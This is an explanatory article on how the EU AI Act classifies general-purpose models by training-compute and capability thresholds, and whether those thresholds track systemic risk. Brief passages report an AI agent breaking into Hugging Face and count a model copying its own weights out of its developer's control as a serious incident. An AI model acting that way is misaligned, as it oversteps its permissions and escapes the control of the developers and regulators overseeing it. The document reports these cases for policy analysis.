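# Classifying AI models as "high-impact" under the EU AI Act: do compute and capability thresholds track risk?

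## The EU rules and the terms they use

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages up to August 2028. Most of the Act covers products and services that use AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. One chapter covers the large models those products are built on, and its heaviest duties fall on companies whose models have "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, unless its developer shows otherwise. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single step of computer arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication.

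Companies, researchers and EU bodies disagree about whether compute and capability thresholds identify the dangerous models, partly because some words have a narrower meaning in the Act than in ordinary speech.

### Models and systems

A model is the component that has learned from data. It consists of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. A system is a product built around one or more models. For example, ChatGPT is a system that uses OpenAI's models to write its replies.

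*Article 3* of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Its point 63 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream systems. A model that only plays chess is not general-purpose, however well it plays. A model's provider is the company, person or public body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge.

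As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The presumption of high-impact capabilities begins at a hundred times that amount of compute, 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

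The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page describes four levels of risk. The top level consists of nine practices that the Act bans outright, including social scoring. The second covers high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting software, programs that score exams and credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan. The third covers systems with only transparency duties, such as chatbots that must disclose that they are machines, and the fourth covers everything else. A system's level depends mostly on its "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider has in mind and describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The strict duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law of July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment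 and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

The Act uses "high-risk" for AI systems and "systemic risk" for general-purpose models. Because a general-purpose model has no single purpose, the Act classifies it chiefly by its capabilities. If a recruitment firm builds CV-sorting software on such a model, the software is a high-risk system because it sorts job applicants. Whether the model carries systemic risk depends on its capabilities, and the answer is the same if another firm uses the model in a recipe app. The European Commission applies this distinction to AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) in its answers to common questions about the Act. An agent may or may not be a high-risk system, while the autonomy and tool use of the model inside it can be a factor in whether that model is classified as carrying systemic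 risk.

### High-impact capabilities and systemic risk

Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the leading general-purpose models. Because the definition is comparative, the level it sets rises whenever the best models improve. It does not mention harm or any particular skill.

Point 65 defines systemic risk partly in terms of harm. A risk is systemic if it is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain, the sequence of companies that build on a model and pass the results on. The market impact may come from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act uses "risk" in its usual technical sense, the probability of a harm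 combined with its severity.

The European Commission's plain-language summary of its guidelines gives risks to fundamental rights, risks to safety and loss of control over a model as examples of systemic risk. In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, described the break-in as a real-world case of the systemic risk that the Act was meant to address.

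### Article 51

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as "with systemic risk" if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it has high-impact capabilities, as shown by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks" (a benchmark is a standard set of test tasks with a score). The second is that the European Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Commission can make this decision, called designation, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

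Annex XIII of the Act holds the criteria for designation. The European Commission's *Recital 111* names these among them:

- the quality or size of the training data set
- the number of business users and end users
- the kinds of input and output that the model handles
- its level of autonomy and scalability
- the tools it has access to

Article 51(2) sets the compute threshold. If the cumulative computation used to train a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities and therefore meets the first condition. The provider can try to rebut this presumption.

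On paper, then, computation is a shortcut to a finding that tests could also deliver. In practice it has carried nearly all the weight. The Commission has the task of specifying the technical tools and benchmarks in delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it makes under powers granted by the Act. The European Commission noted in 2025 that until it adopts one, a developer building a model from scratch has a duty to notify only if the model crosses the compute threshold. (A separate figure applies to companies that modify somebody else's model.)

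Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for instance when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The thresholds can therefore change without a new vote on the whole Act. The text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, after the amending law, still sets the compute threshold at 10^25, and news coverage up to early December 2026 shows no delegated act that changes it.

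### What classification brings

*Article 53* of the AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

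Classification adds a second set of duties, starting with notifying the Commission. The provider must do this within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. Because developers reserve computing capacity well ahead, the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation before the main training run starts and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The notification must give the estimated computation, to two significant figures, and the method used to estimate it.

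Article 55, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, sets out the provider's continuing duties. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave badly. It must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that hold it from attack. A serious incident is one that causes a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission also counts the theft of a model's parameters, and a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's control, as serious incidents. The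 provider must keep assessing and mitigating systemic risks for as long as it develops the model or keeps it on the market.

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider for an intentional or negligent breach, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million, including the largest developers. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Breaches include refusing the Commission access to a model for evaluation and giving it misleading information.

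The duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, fine providers, and order corrective measures up to a recall from the market. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The rules apply regardless of where a company is located, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among those in scope.

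The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation of models, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

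### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It differs from a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second. The Act's threshold applies to the total, regardless of how long training takes.

For a language model there is a simple estimate. The model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer first runs a forward pass through the network to predict what comes next, and this takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. It then runs a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change to make the prediction better, which costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

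training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published its figures. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This agrees with the training compute reported in Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and is nearly four times the threshold. The result depends on both model size and the amount of training data. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses the same formula to get 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. That is more than twice as much text as the Llama model was trained on, but Qwen3-8B's total compute is less than a twentieth of Llama's and about a sixth of the threshold.

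The formula is an approximation for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, which processes each token with only part of the network. For these, *UberWeb* counts only the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them on each token would be counted as having 50 billion.

Providers can also calculate compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. In one of its worked examples, the European Commission assumes Nvidia H100 chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. At those values, a developer needs about 5.6 million chip-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP, or roughly 23 days on 10,000 chips.

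The cumulative amount of compute in the Act includes the main training run, later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the production of synthetic training data. Neither calculation gives the legal total if it covers only the main training run.

### From computation to risk

Recital 111 gives the reasoning behind the threshold. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law; they guide interpretation but impose no duties. The legislators reason that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, so a regulator looking for risky models should look for capable ones. But capability is hard to establish, and its full range may become clear only after a model is on the market. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, and the recital calls it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", so the threshold uses compute as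 a proxy for capability.

A crude screen of this sort can help the AI Office choose which general-purpose models to evaluate fully, since its AI safety team could hardly evaluate them all. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, 38 of them on that team.

The compute threshold could identify advanced models fairly well but dangerous ones poorly, because it uses compute to estimate capability and capability to estimate risk, and each step adds error. In a hypothetical case where compute correlated with capability at 0.8, capability correlated with risk at 0.6, and compute had no other connection with risk, compute would correlate with risk at only 0.48.

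Researchers can check whether compute predicts capability by looking at models and their test scores, but the Act links capability to risk partly by definition. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, so a harm that any mediocre model could cause doesn't count as one, however grave. This keeps the Act's categories consistent but doesn't establish whether the most advanced models are the most likely to do serious damage. A widely used model can also affect the market without being especially capable, and Recital 111 treats reach as a ground for classification in its own right.

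Under the same recital, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". However, when the European Commission explained its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, it called training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but the most suitable approach for now.

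## What "very capable" and "high-impact" mean

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators settled on the definition of high-impact capabilities in the last weeks of 2023, after trying several other ways to name and classify the models that worried them. The definition ranks models against each other but does not establish how dangerous any of them is.

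### The 2023 negotiations

The AI Act needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, and the Commission took part in the talks. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed safety duties for every "foundation model", roughly what the Act now calls a general-purpose AI model. By the negotiating round of 24 October, it had given up uniform rules in favour of tiered ones (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023, *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*).

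Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, proposed the tiers. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement by an industry association, describes three of them. All foundation models would have transparency duties. "Very capable foundation models", which Spain proposed to define by computing power, would have additional duties. A separate tier would cover widely used general-purpose systems, based on their number of registered business or retail users. Spain acknowledged in its document that "very capable" had no widely accepted definition.

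In November 2023, "high-impact" replaced "very capable". Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports a Spanish proposal of 7 November under which the Commission would supervise foundation models and have testers attack the "high-impact" ones to find weaknesses. The criteria for "high-impact" were still in dispute. The Council wanted the Commission to set them within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while the Parliament wanted them in the Act itself. IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria* reports that Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's side, drafted four preliminary criteria, with firm thresholds, for a meeting on 9 November. Brussels Signal's *Spain working to rescue EU AI regulation amid French revolt* (2023) describes a Spanish variant from the same month that used thresholds for users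 and training data.

"High-impact" can also refer to a model's effect on society rather than its capability. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, proposed a high-impact tier for models with demonstrated impact on society, measured by the number of paying customers, applications built on the model, users of those applications, or queries. Under this definition, a mediocre model built into thousands of products could qualify when a brilliant one that hardly anybody uses would not. Regulators could apply such a test only after a model was widely used.

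Meanwhile, the tiers themselves were at risk because France, Germany and Italy had come out against binding rules for foundation models and favoured self-regulation through a code of conduct. Kohn and van Neerven attribute the change to pressure from national AI companies, particularly the French start-up Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha, which feared falling further behind American and Chinese competitors. At a Council working-group meeting on 9 November, the Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early because there was nothing more to discuss.

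The Commission proposed a compromise on 19 November. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and kept extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which would initially be measured by computing power. Shortly before ambassadors met on 1 December, the three governments still did not support Spain's approach, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

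The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft from the final days of the talks, contains both the definition of high-impact capabilities now in Article 3(64) and the presumption at 10^25 FLOP. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the agreement, reports that negotiators had debated thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26, a 100,000-fold range. Impact in Stanford's sense remained only in the draft's annex. A bracketed passage there presumed that a model had a high impact on the market once it was available to 10,000 registered business users.

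The draft defined systemic risk as requiring both a significant market impact through reach and actual or foreseeable harm, whereas the final Act joins the two conditions with "or". The negotiators reached their provisional agreement overnight on 8–9 December.

### Three objections

In its October 2023 non-paper (an informal position paper), *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google objected to sorting models by what went into them, arguing that compute, training data and user numbers do not determine how risky a model is. It gave the example of two models trained with the same number of FLOP. One developer checks its data for errors and bias and keeps testing the model for safety after release, and the other does neither. Both models fall on the same side of any compute threshold. Google also noted that a model with few users can have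 large-scale consequences if those users make decisions in critical sectors, while millions of people may use another model for trivial tasks.

Google wanted performance tests instead, and compared them to crash tests for cars. But it called the existing tests "very nascent" and warned that capability differs from risk even when a test measures capability well. A less capable model may be more dangerous if someone uses it in a sensitive field, or if its developer releases it in a form that lets people remove the safety filters. Google acknowledged that it was proposing a better proxy for risk. It also wanted voluntary codes to settle the details, which would suit Google because it was likely to have models in the top tier. It described "very capable" models as those that perform significantly better than other AI systems across a wide range of tasks.

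The European AI Forum, whose statement Aleph Alpha and two other AI companies joined, went further than Google and denied any correlation between FLOP and a model's capabilities, beyond the fact that a model with a high figure may be large. Google had accepted that scale and capability go together when architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same. The Forum offered no data for its claim, and it described FLOPS as operations per second, which is a measure of speed. Its complaint about the missing definition was sounder, because without one nobody could check whether a threshold identified the right models. The Forum proposed sorting models by openness. Developers who published their model and its risk documentation would have no further duties, while closed models would face outside testing before release and independent audits afterwards.

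In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, argued that the agreed rules were too weak. He wrote that even models trained with 10^24 FLOP posed safety and cybersecurity risks, and he called the minimum duties for them "toothless". By his count, only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two others exceeded 10^25 FLOP at the time. He wanted the Commission to lower the threshold to 10^24, which he thought would bring in GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. He cited an estimate that compliance would add roughly 1% to the cost of developing such models. He named dangers including malware and biological or chemical terrorism, but did not measure how much these models increased them.

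His proposal to include GPT-3.5 does not fit the definition well. In December 2023 the model was plainly weaker than GPT-4 and did not match the most advanced models, so the case for including it has to be based on the harm it could do.

### Relative and absolute definitions

Article 3(64) is a relative definition because a model's status depends on how it compares with other models. An absolute definition would specify an ability and a level, such as being able to guide someone with no biology training through making a dangerous virus. Whether a model met that definition would not depend on what other models could do.

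The negotiators listed dangerous model abilities in a recital of the December draft. These include lowering the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, interfering with critical infrastructure, and self-copying or training other models. The list explains systemic risk, but the definition of high-impact capabilities mentions none of these abilities.

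A prominent paper of July 2023, quoted in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, also linked compute to danger. It suggested that any model trained with more than some amount of compute, for example 10^26 FLOP, could have "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The Act adopted this method but set a lower threshold and used the words "high-impact" instead. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* finds it unclear whether the two phrases mean the same thing. Read literally, they don't, as three cases show.

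#### A model that falls behind

GPT-4 was among the most advanced models when the negotiators finished their work. Later models have far surpassed it, so under Article 3(64) it no longer has high-impact capabilities, even if it can still do everything it could do in 2023. A new model released in 2026 with the same abilities would not have high-impact capabilities either.

There is a case for this when people planning an attack can get help from better models. They will probably use the best model available, so an old one adds little danger. But if the better models refuse dangerous requests, or their developers restrict access, an older model whose weights anyone can download may be the most useful one they can get.

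A finished model's training compute doesn't fall when a rival releases something better, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP stays above the compute presumption's threshold unless the Commission raises it. The model may therefore still be presumed to have high-impact capabilities after it no longer meets the definition. Article 3(64) also doesn't specify a date for the comparison, which could be the day of the model's release or the day the Commission examines it.

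#### A year of harmless leaders

Suppose that in some year the best general-purpose models are excellent translators and tutors but cannot help anyone do serious harm. The most advanced of them would still have high-impact capabilities, because a model only has to match the most advanced models, and every model matches itself. Some models will therefore always meet the definition. The most advanced models in 2026 are not harmless, but the definition would treat them the same way if they were.

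This error costs fairly little. The developer pays for the evaluation of a harmless model, and no one would know the model was harmless without evaluating it.

The opposite situation is more worrying, because dangerous abilities might spread to dozens of ordinary models while only the few most advanced ones would meet the definition. Under Article 3(65), a danger could even stop being systemic because it had become common. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* observes that most of the risks in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 had already appeared in smaller predecessors. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, see no clear reason why large-scale manipulation, discrimination or hallucination (fluent but false output) should count as systemic only when the most advanced models cause it.

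#### A specialist with one dangerous skill

The AI model ESM3 designs proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, its three-dimensional shape or keywords for its function, and the model fills in what is missing. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) considered how its abilities could help with the seven steps of a biological attack, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judged that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier: design, building, learning from tests and weaponisation. They call this judgement subjective and cite other researchers who think that current biological tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk.

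Even if ESM3 is dangerous, the test for high-impact capabilities probably doesn't apply to it, because the Act applies that test only to general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines describe these as models that generate language or turn text into images or video, and ESM3 does neither. The guidelines list models built specifically for weather patterns or physical systems as examples that aren't general-purpose.

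Qureshi and colleagues write that the smallest version of ESM3, which anyone can download, took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about ten times the guidelines' lower threshold. But they also report that it has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that would take only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The published figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, much better. If the figure is for that version, the downloadable one does not meet the guidelines' compute criterion either.

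A court could still read "general-purpose" broadly enough to include ESM3. It would then have to decide which abilities to compare, since Article 3(64) doesn't specify whether a model must match the leading models in every ability or only one. ESM3 cannot write a sentence, but it may well design proteins better than any chatbot. Annex XIII suggests comparing models within the same modality, meaning the kind of input or output, because it refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each modality and gives biological sequences as an example.

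An absolute definition would make clear which abilities count, but it would not by itself bring ESM3 under these rules. As long as the rules cover only general-purpose models, they will exclude dangerous specialised models, however the Act defines danger.

### What each definition is good for

A relative definition helps regulators decide which models to examine. If new abilities tend to appear first in the most capable models, regulators who examine those models may find dangers that nobody has listed yet.

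An absolute definition is more useful for deciding what a developer must do. If a model can help a novice make a pathogen, its developer should protect the weights and filter requests, however capable other models are. Developers can also plan for a fixed level of ability without having to predict how good their rivals' next models will be.

The drawback is that someone has to list the dangers, and the law will miss any they omit. Each item also needs a reliable test, and Google's point about immature tests applies here. In 2023, legislators would have had to set levels for abilities that nobody could measure well. A relative definition only partly avoids this problem, because deciding whether one model matches another still requires measuring both, which legislators could postpone by using compute.

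Under the Act, providers assess a model's danger after it is classified, so the relative definition only decides which providers must do the assessment. That works as a first screen, but it leaves some models unassessed, such as a freely downloadable model somewhat behind the frontier.

### Whether the definition fits Recital 111

Recital 111 requires thresholds to be "strong predictors" of systemic risk as well as capabilities, so serving as a first screen is not enough. The relative definition works well enough for testing whether a threshold predicts capabilities, because researchers can check whether it identifies the models at the frontier.

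Ranking models by capability is a poor guide to systemic risk, because the Act defines systemic risk by reference to the most advanced models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* calls the definitions "tautologically structured", and a capability ranking cannot show which models do the most harm.

The recital also includes factors that do not belong in a ranking. In the European Commission's reproduction of the text, thresholds may take into account how a provider will place the model on the market and how many users it may affect. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's vice-president for technology, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act quoted the recital's wording on capabilities "or" reach. They read the Act as allowing classification by size, impact and reach as well as by capability.

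The choice between a relative and an absolute reading matters most when the Commission updates the compute threshold. The Act doesn't specify whether better algorithms and hardware should raise or lower it. Suppose that frontier models initially take 10^25 FLOP to train, and that each year better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of ability. After three years, a developer can reach the original level with 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator who considers that level dangerous should lower the threshold to match.

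Suppose also that the leading developers quadruple their training compute every year. After three years they use 64 times as much, or 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and a regulator who wants to cover only models that match the leaders' should raise the threshold towards that figure. The two answers differ by a factor of 512. Hacker calls for lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP, but the wording of Article 3(64) supports raising it.

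## Whether training compute predicts capability

A compute threshold can identify the most advanced models only if models trained with more compute are usually more capable. Good evidence supports this across the full range of language model sizes. The evidence is weaker for models of similar size and for particular skills, and the relationship has weakened since negotiators chose 10^25 FLOP as the threshold in 2023.

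### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Lennart Heim also helped write a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. The study gives the views of outside experts, not the Commission's. The two papers share an author and much of their reasoning, so neither is independent support for the other.

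The central premise of compute thresholds is that training compute correlates with capability. The other reasons for using them are practical. For example, developers can estimate compute before training starts, which gives them time to take precautions such as protecting the weights from theft during the training run.

Outsiders can also partly check the compute figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and can report this without seeing the model's design or training data. But Erben and colleagues point out that such records give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, and that around 75% of data centres are outside Europe. The check is also less useful when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group.

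Training compute also correlates with cost, so a compute threshold can spare start-ups and universities. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run $70 million, counting only chip rental at an optimistic $1.80 an hour. At the 50% utilisation in the Commission's worked example, the smaller run would take 5.6 million chip-hours and cost about $10 million at that price. These costs fall over time because the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years.

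Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to manipulate. A developer might lower a model's score on one test without making it much less capable, but training it with less compute and the same algorithms makes it worse.

Training compute's practical advantages would matter little if it did not correlate with capability, since a developer's electricity use is also predictable, checkable and related to cost. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and want regulators to use it as an initial filter for deciding which models to examine more closely.

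### Scaling laws

The evidence for the correlation comes from research into how a language model's errors shrink as the model grows. Researchers usually measure error by the loss. At each point in a test text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. If the model assigns that token a probability of 25%, the loss on it is 1.39, and if it assigns 50%, the loss is 0.69.

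Loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters and training text, and researchers call these regularities scaling laws. A widely used one, published in 2022, has this form:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β by training many models and fitting the curve to their results. The returns diminish quickly. If α were 0.3, halving the second term would take about ten times as many parameters.

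Compute enters the formula only indirectly. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer can use the same amount to train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot, and the loss will differ. Compute therefore predicts loss well only if developers balance model size and training text sensibly, which they were not doing before 2022. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, calculated that following the 2022 law reduces the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of frontier models.

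Scaling laws are patterns in past results, and no theory guarantees that they will continue. They also describe loss, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and no one regulates models for that skill.

### From next-word error to test scores

The evidence is strongest for loss itself. Ho and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered results from around 200 papers and tested 25 models. They had enough data to analyse 231 models from 2012 to 2023, whose training compute spanned more than eight orders of magnitude. Loss was measured on two sets of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of text. Models trained with more compute clearly tended to have lower loss. The team estimates that growth in compute accounted for 60–95% of the improvement over the period and better algorithms for the rest.

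Their preferred formula fitted held-out results closely, with an R² of about 0.91 (1 would be a perfect fit). But it used a model's size, data and publication date, so 0.91 does not measure how well compute alone predicts loss. The trend was also easier to see because the largest training run was over a hundred million times the size of the smallest. A regulator has the harder task of distinguishing models just above a threshold from those just below it.

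The link is weaker for broad test scores. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, to its training compute, release period and developer. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models and 45% among models from ten major developers.

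Compute still had a large effect. With developer and period held constant, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 69%. But models differed greatly in how efficiently they used compute. Even after allowing for developer and period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

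At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. This figure comes from breaking down the scores of individual leading models, chiefly Llama 2 70B (77%) and GPT-4.5 (88%), rather than comparing many frontier models. It also depends on a guess about GPT-4.5's compute, since OpenAI has not published the model's size. The paper reports that the top models' compute rose almost 5,000-fold, and since Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, this implies around 4 × 10^27 for GPT-4.5. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, assumes only ten times GPT-4's compute, which would probably mean a few times 10^26. If the paper's estimate is too high, so is the 88%. GPT-4.5 also appears inefficient for an OpenAI model in the regression, as one would expect if its compute were overestimated.

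Combining many tests gives a clearer trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, merged 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. Their method assumes nothing about compute, yet capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Erben and colleagues are more cautious, writing that compute "weakly correlates" with performance aggregated over many tasks.

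### Single tasks

Compute is a poor guide to any particular skill. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 tasks from an earlier study and finds only 18 (39%) where performance improved predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too erratically to predict or showed no trend. These predictions were based on loss, so predicting performance from compute would add any error in predicting loss from compute.

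Small changes in the test also affected the results. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, performance rose smoothly in one research group's results but went up and down in another's. The groups used different numbers of answer choices, among other things. Some of the irregularity may come from testing small models. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, one group found no trend because its models, all with a billion parameters or fewer, were too similar in loss.

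All-or-nothing scoring explains some of the sudden jumps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and earns credit only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of such problems. At 90% it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%, so the score rises sharply while the underlying skill improves gradually. Such a jump can still matter in practice, because attack code also works only if every step is right.

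Loss is a better guide to capability when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a paper on using small training runs to learn about large ones, cites research in which loss corresponded to capability across model sizes and designs when the pre-training data were fixed. Competing companies train on different data, so loss is more useful to a developer planning its next model than to a regulator comparing models from several companies.

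The negotiators listed specific dangerous skills, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Training compute may indicate that a model is broadly advanced without showing whether it has any of these skills.

### Hooker's critique and algorithmic progress

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published a critique of compute thresholds in 2024. In Erben and colleagues' summary, she argued that the relationship between compute and capability is increasingly unpredictable and that smaller models often outperform larger ones. She argued that training compute leaves out data quality and optimisation techniques, and that a fixed threshold may soon be obsolete. She saw no clear scientific justification for the particular numbers in EU and US rules. Heim and Koessler reply that she raises relevant challenges but lacks nuance about what a threshold can do as a first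 filter.

Algorithmic progress supports her point about smaller models. It means reaching the same performance with less compute, for instance through a better network design or training procedure. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that switching to the transformer, the design behind most current language models, gave the same gain as using about seven times as much compute with older designs, though their interval runs from 3 to 46.

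The same paper estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, falling by a factor of nearly three a year. The preferred model's 95% interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 a year. The later paper by Ho and colleagues, from December 2025, used the combined capability scale instead of loss. Its central estimate was a factor of six a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

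Small differences in the yearly rate compound. The table shows how much compute a new model would need to match one that originally took 10^25 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 50 times | 2 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^19 |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, then after three years a new model could match one trained at the threshold with less than a twentieth of the compute. If it falls by a factor of six, the new model would need less than 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's rule of thumb for treating a model as general-purpose.

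The uncertainty comes mainly from how Ho and colleagues estimated the capability gained from extra compute. They needed groups of models that shared the same algorithms and training data but differed in compute. Only three groups had usable data, each made up of four models from Meta's Llama series. The original Llama models implied a fall of 5 times a year, Llama 2 implied 4, and Llama 3.1 implied 20. The team doubted the last figure but had no strong reason to leave it out.

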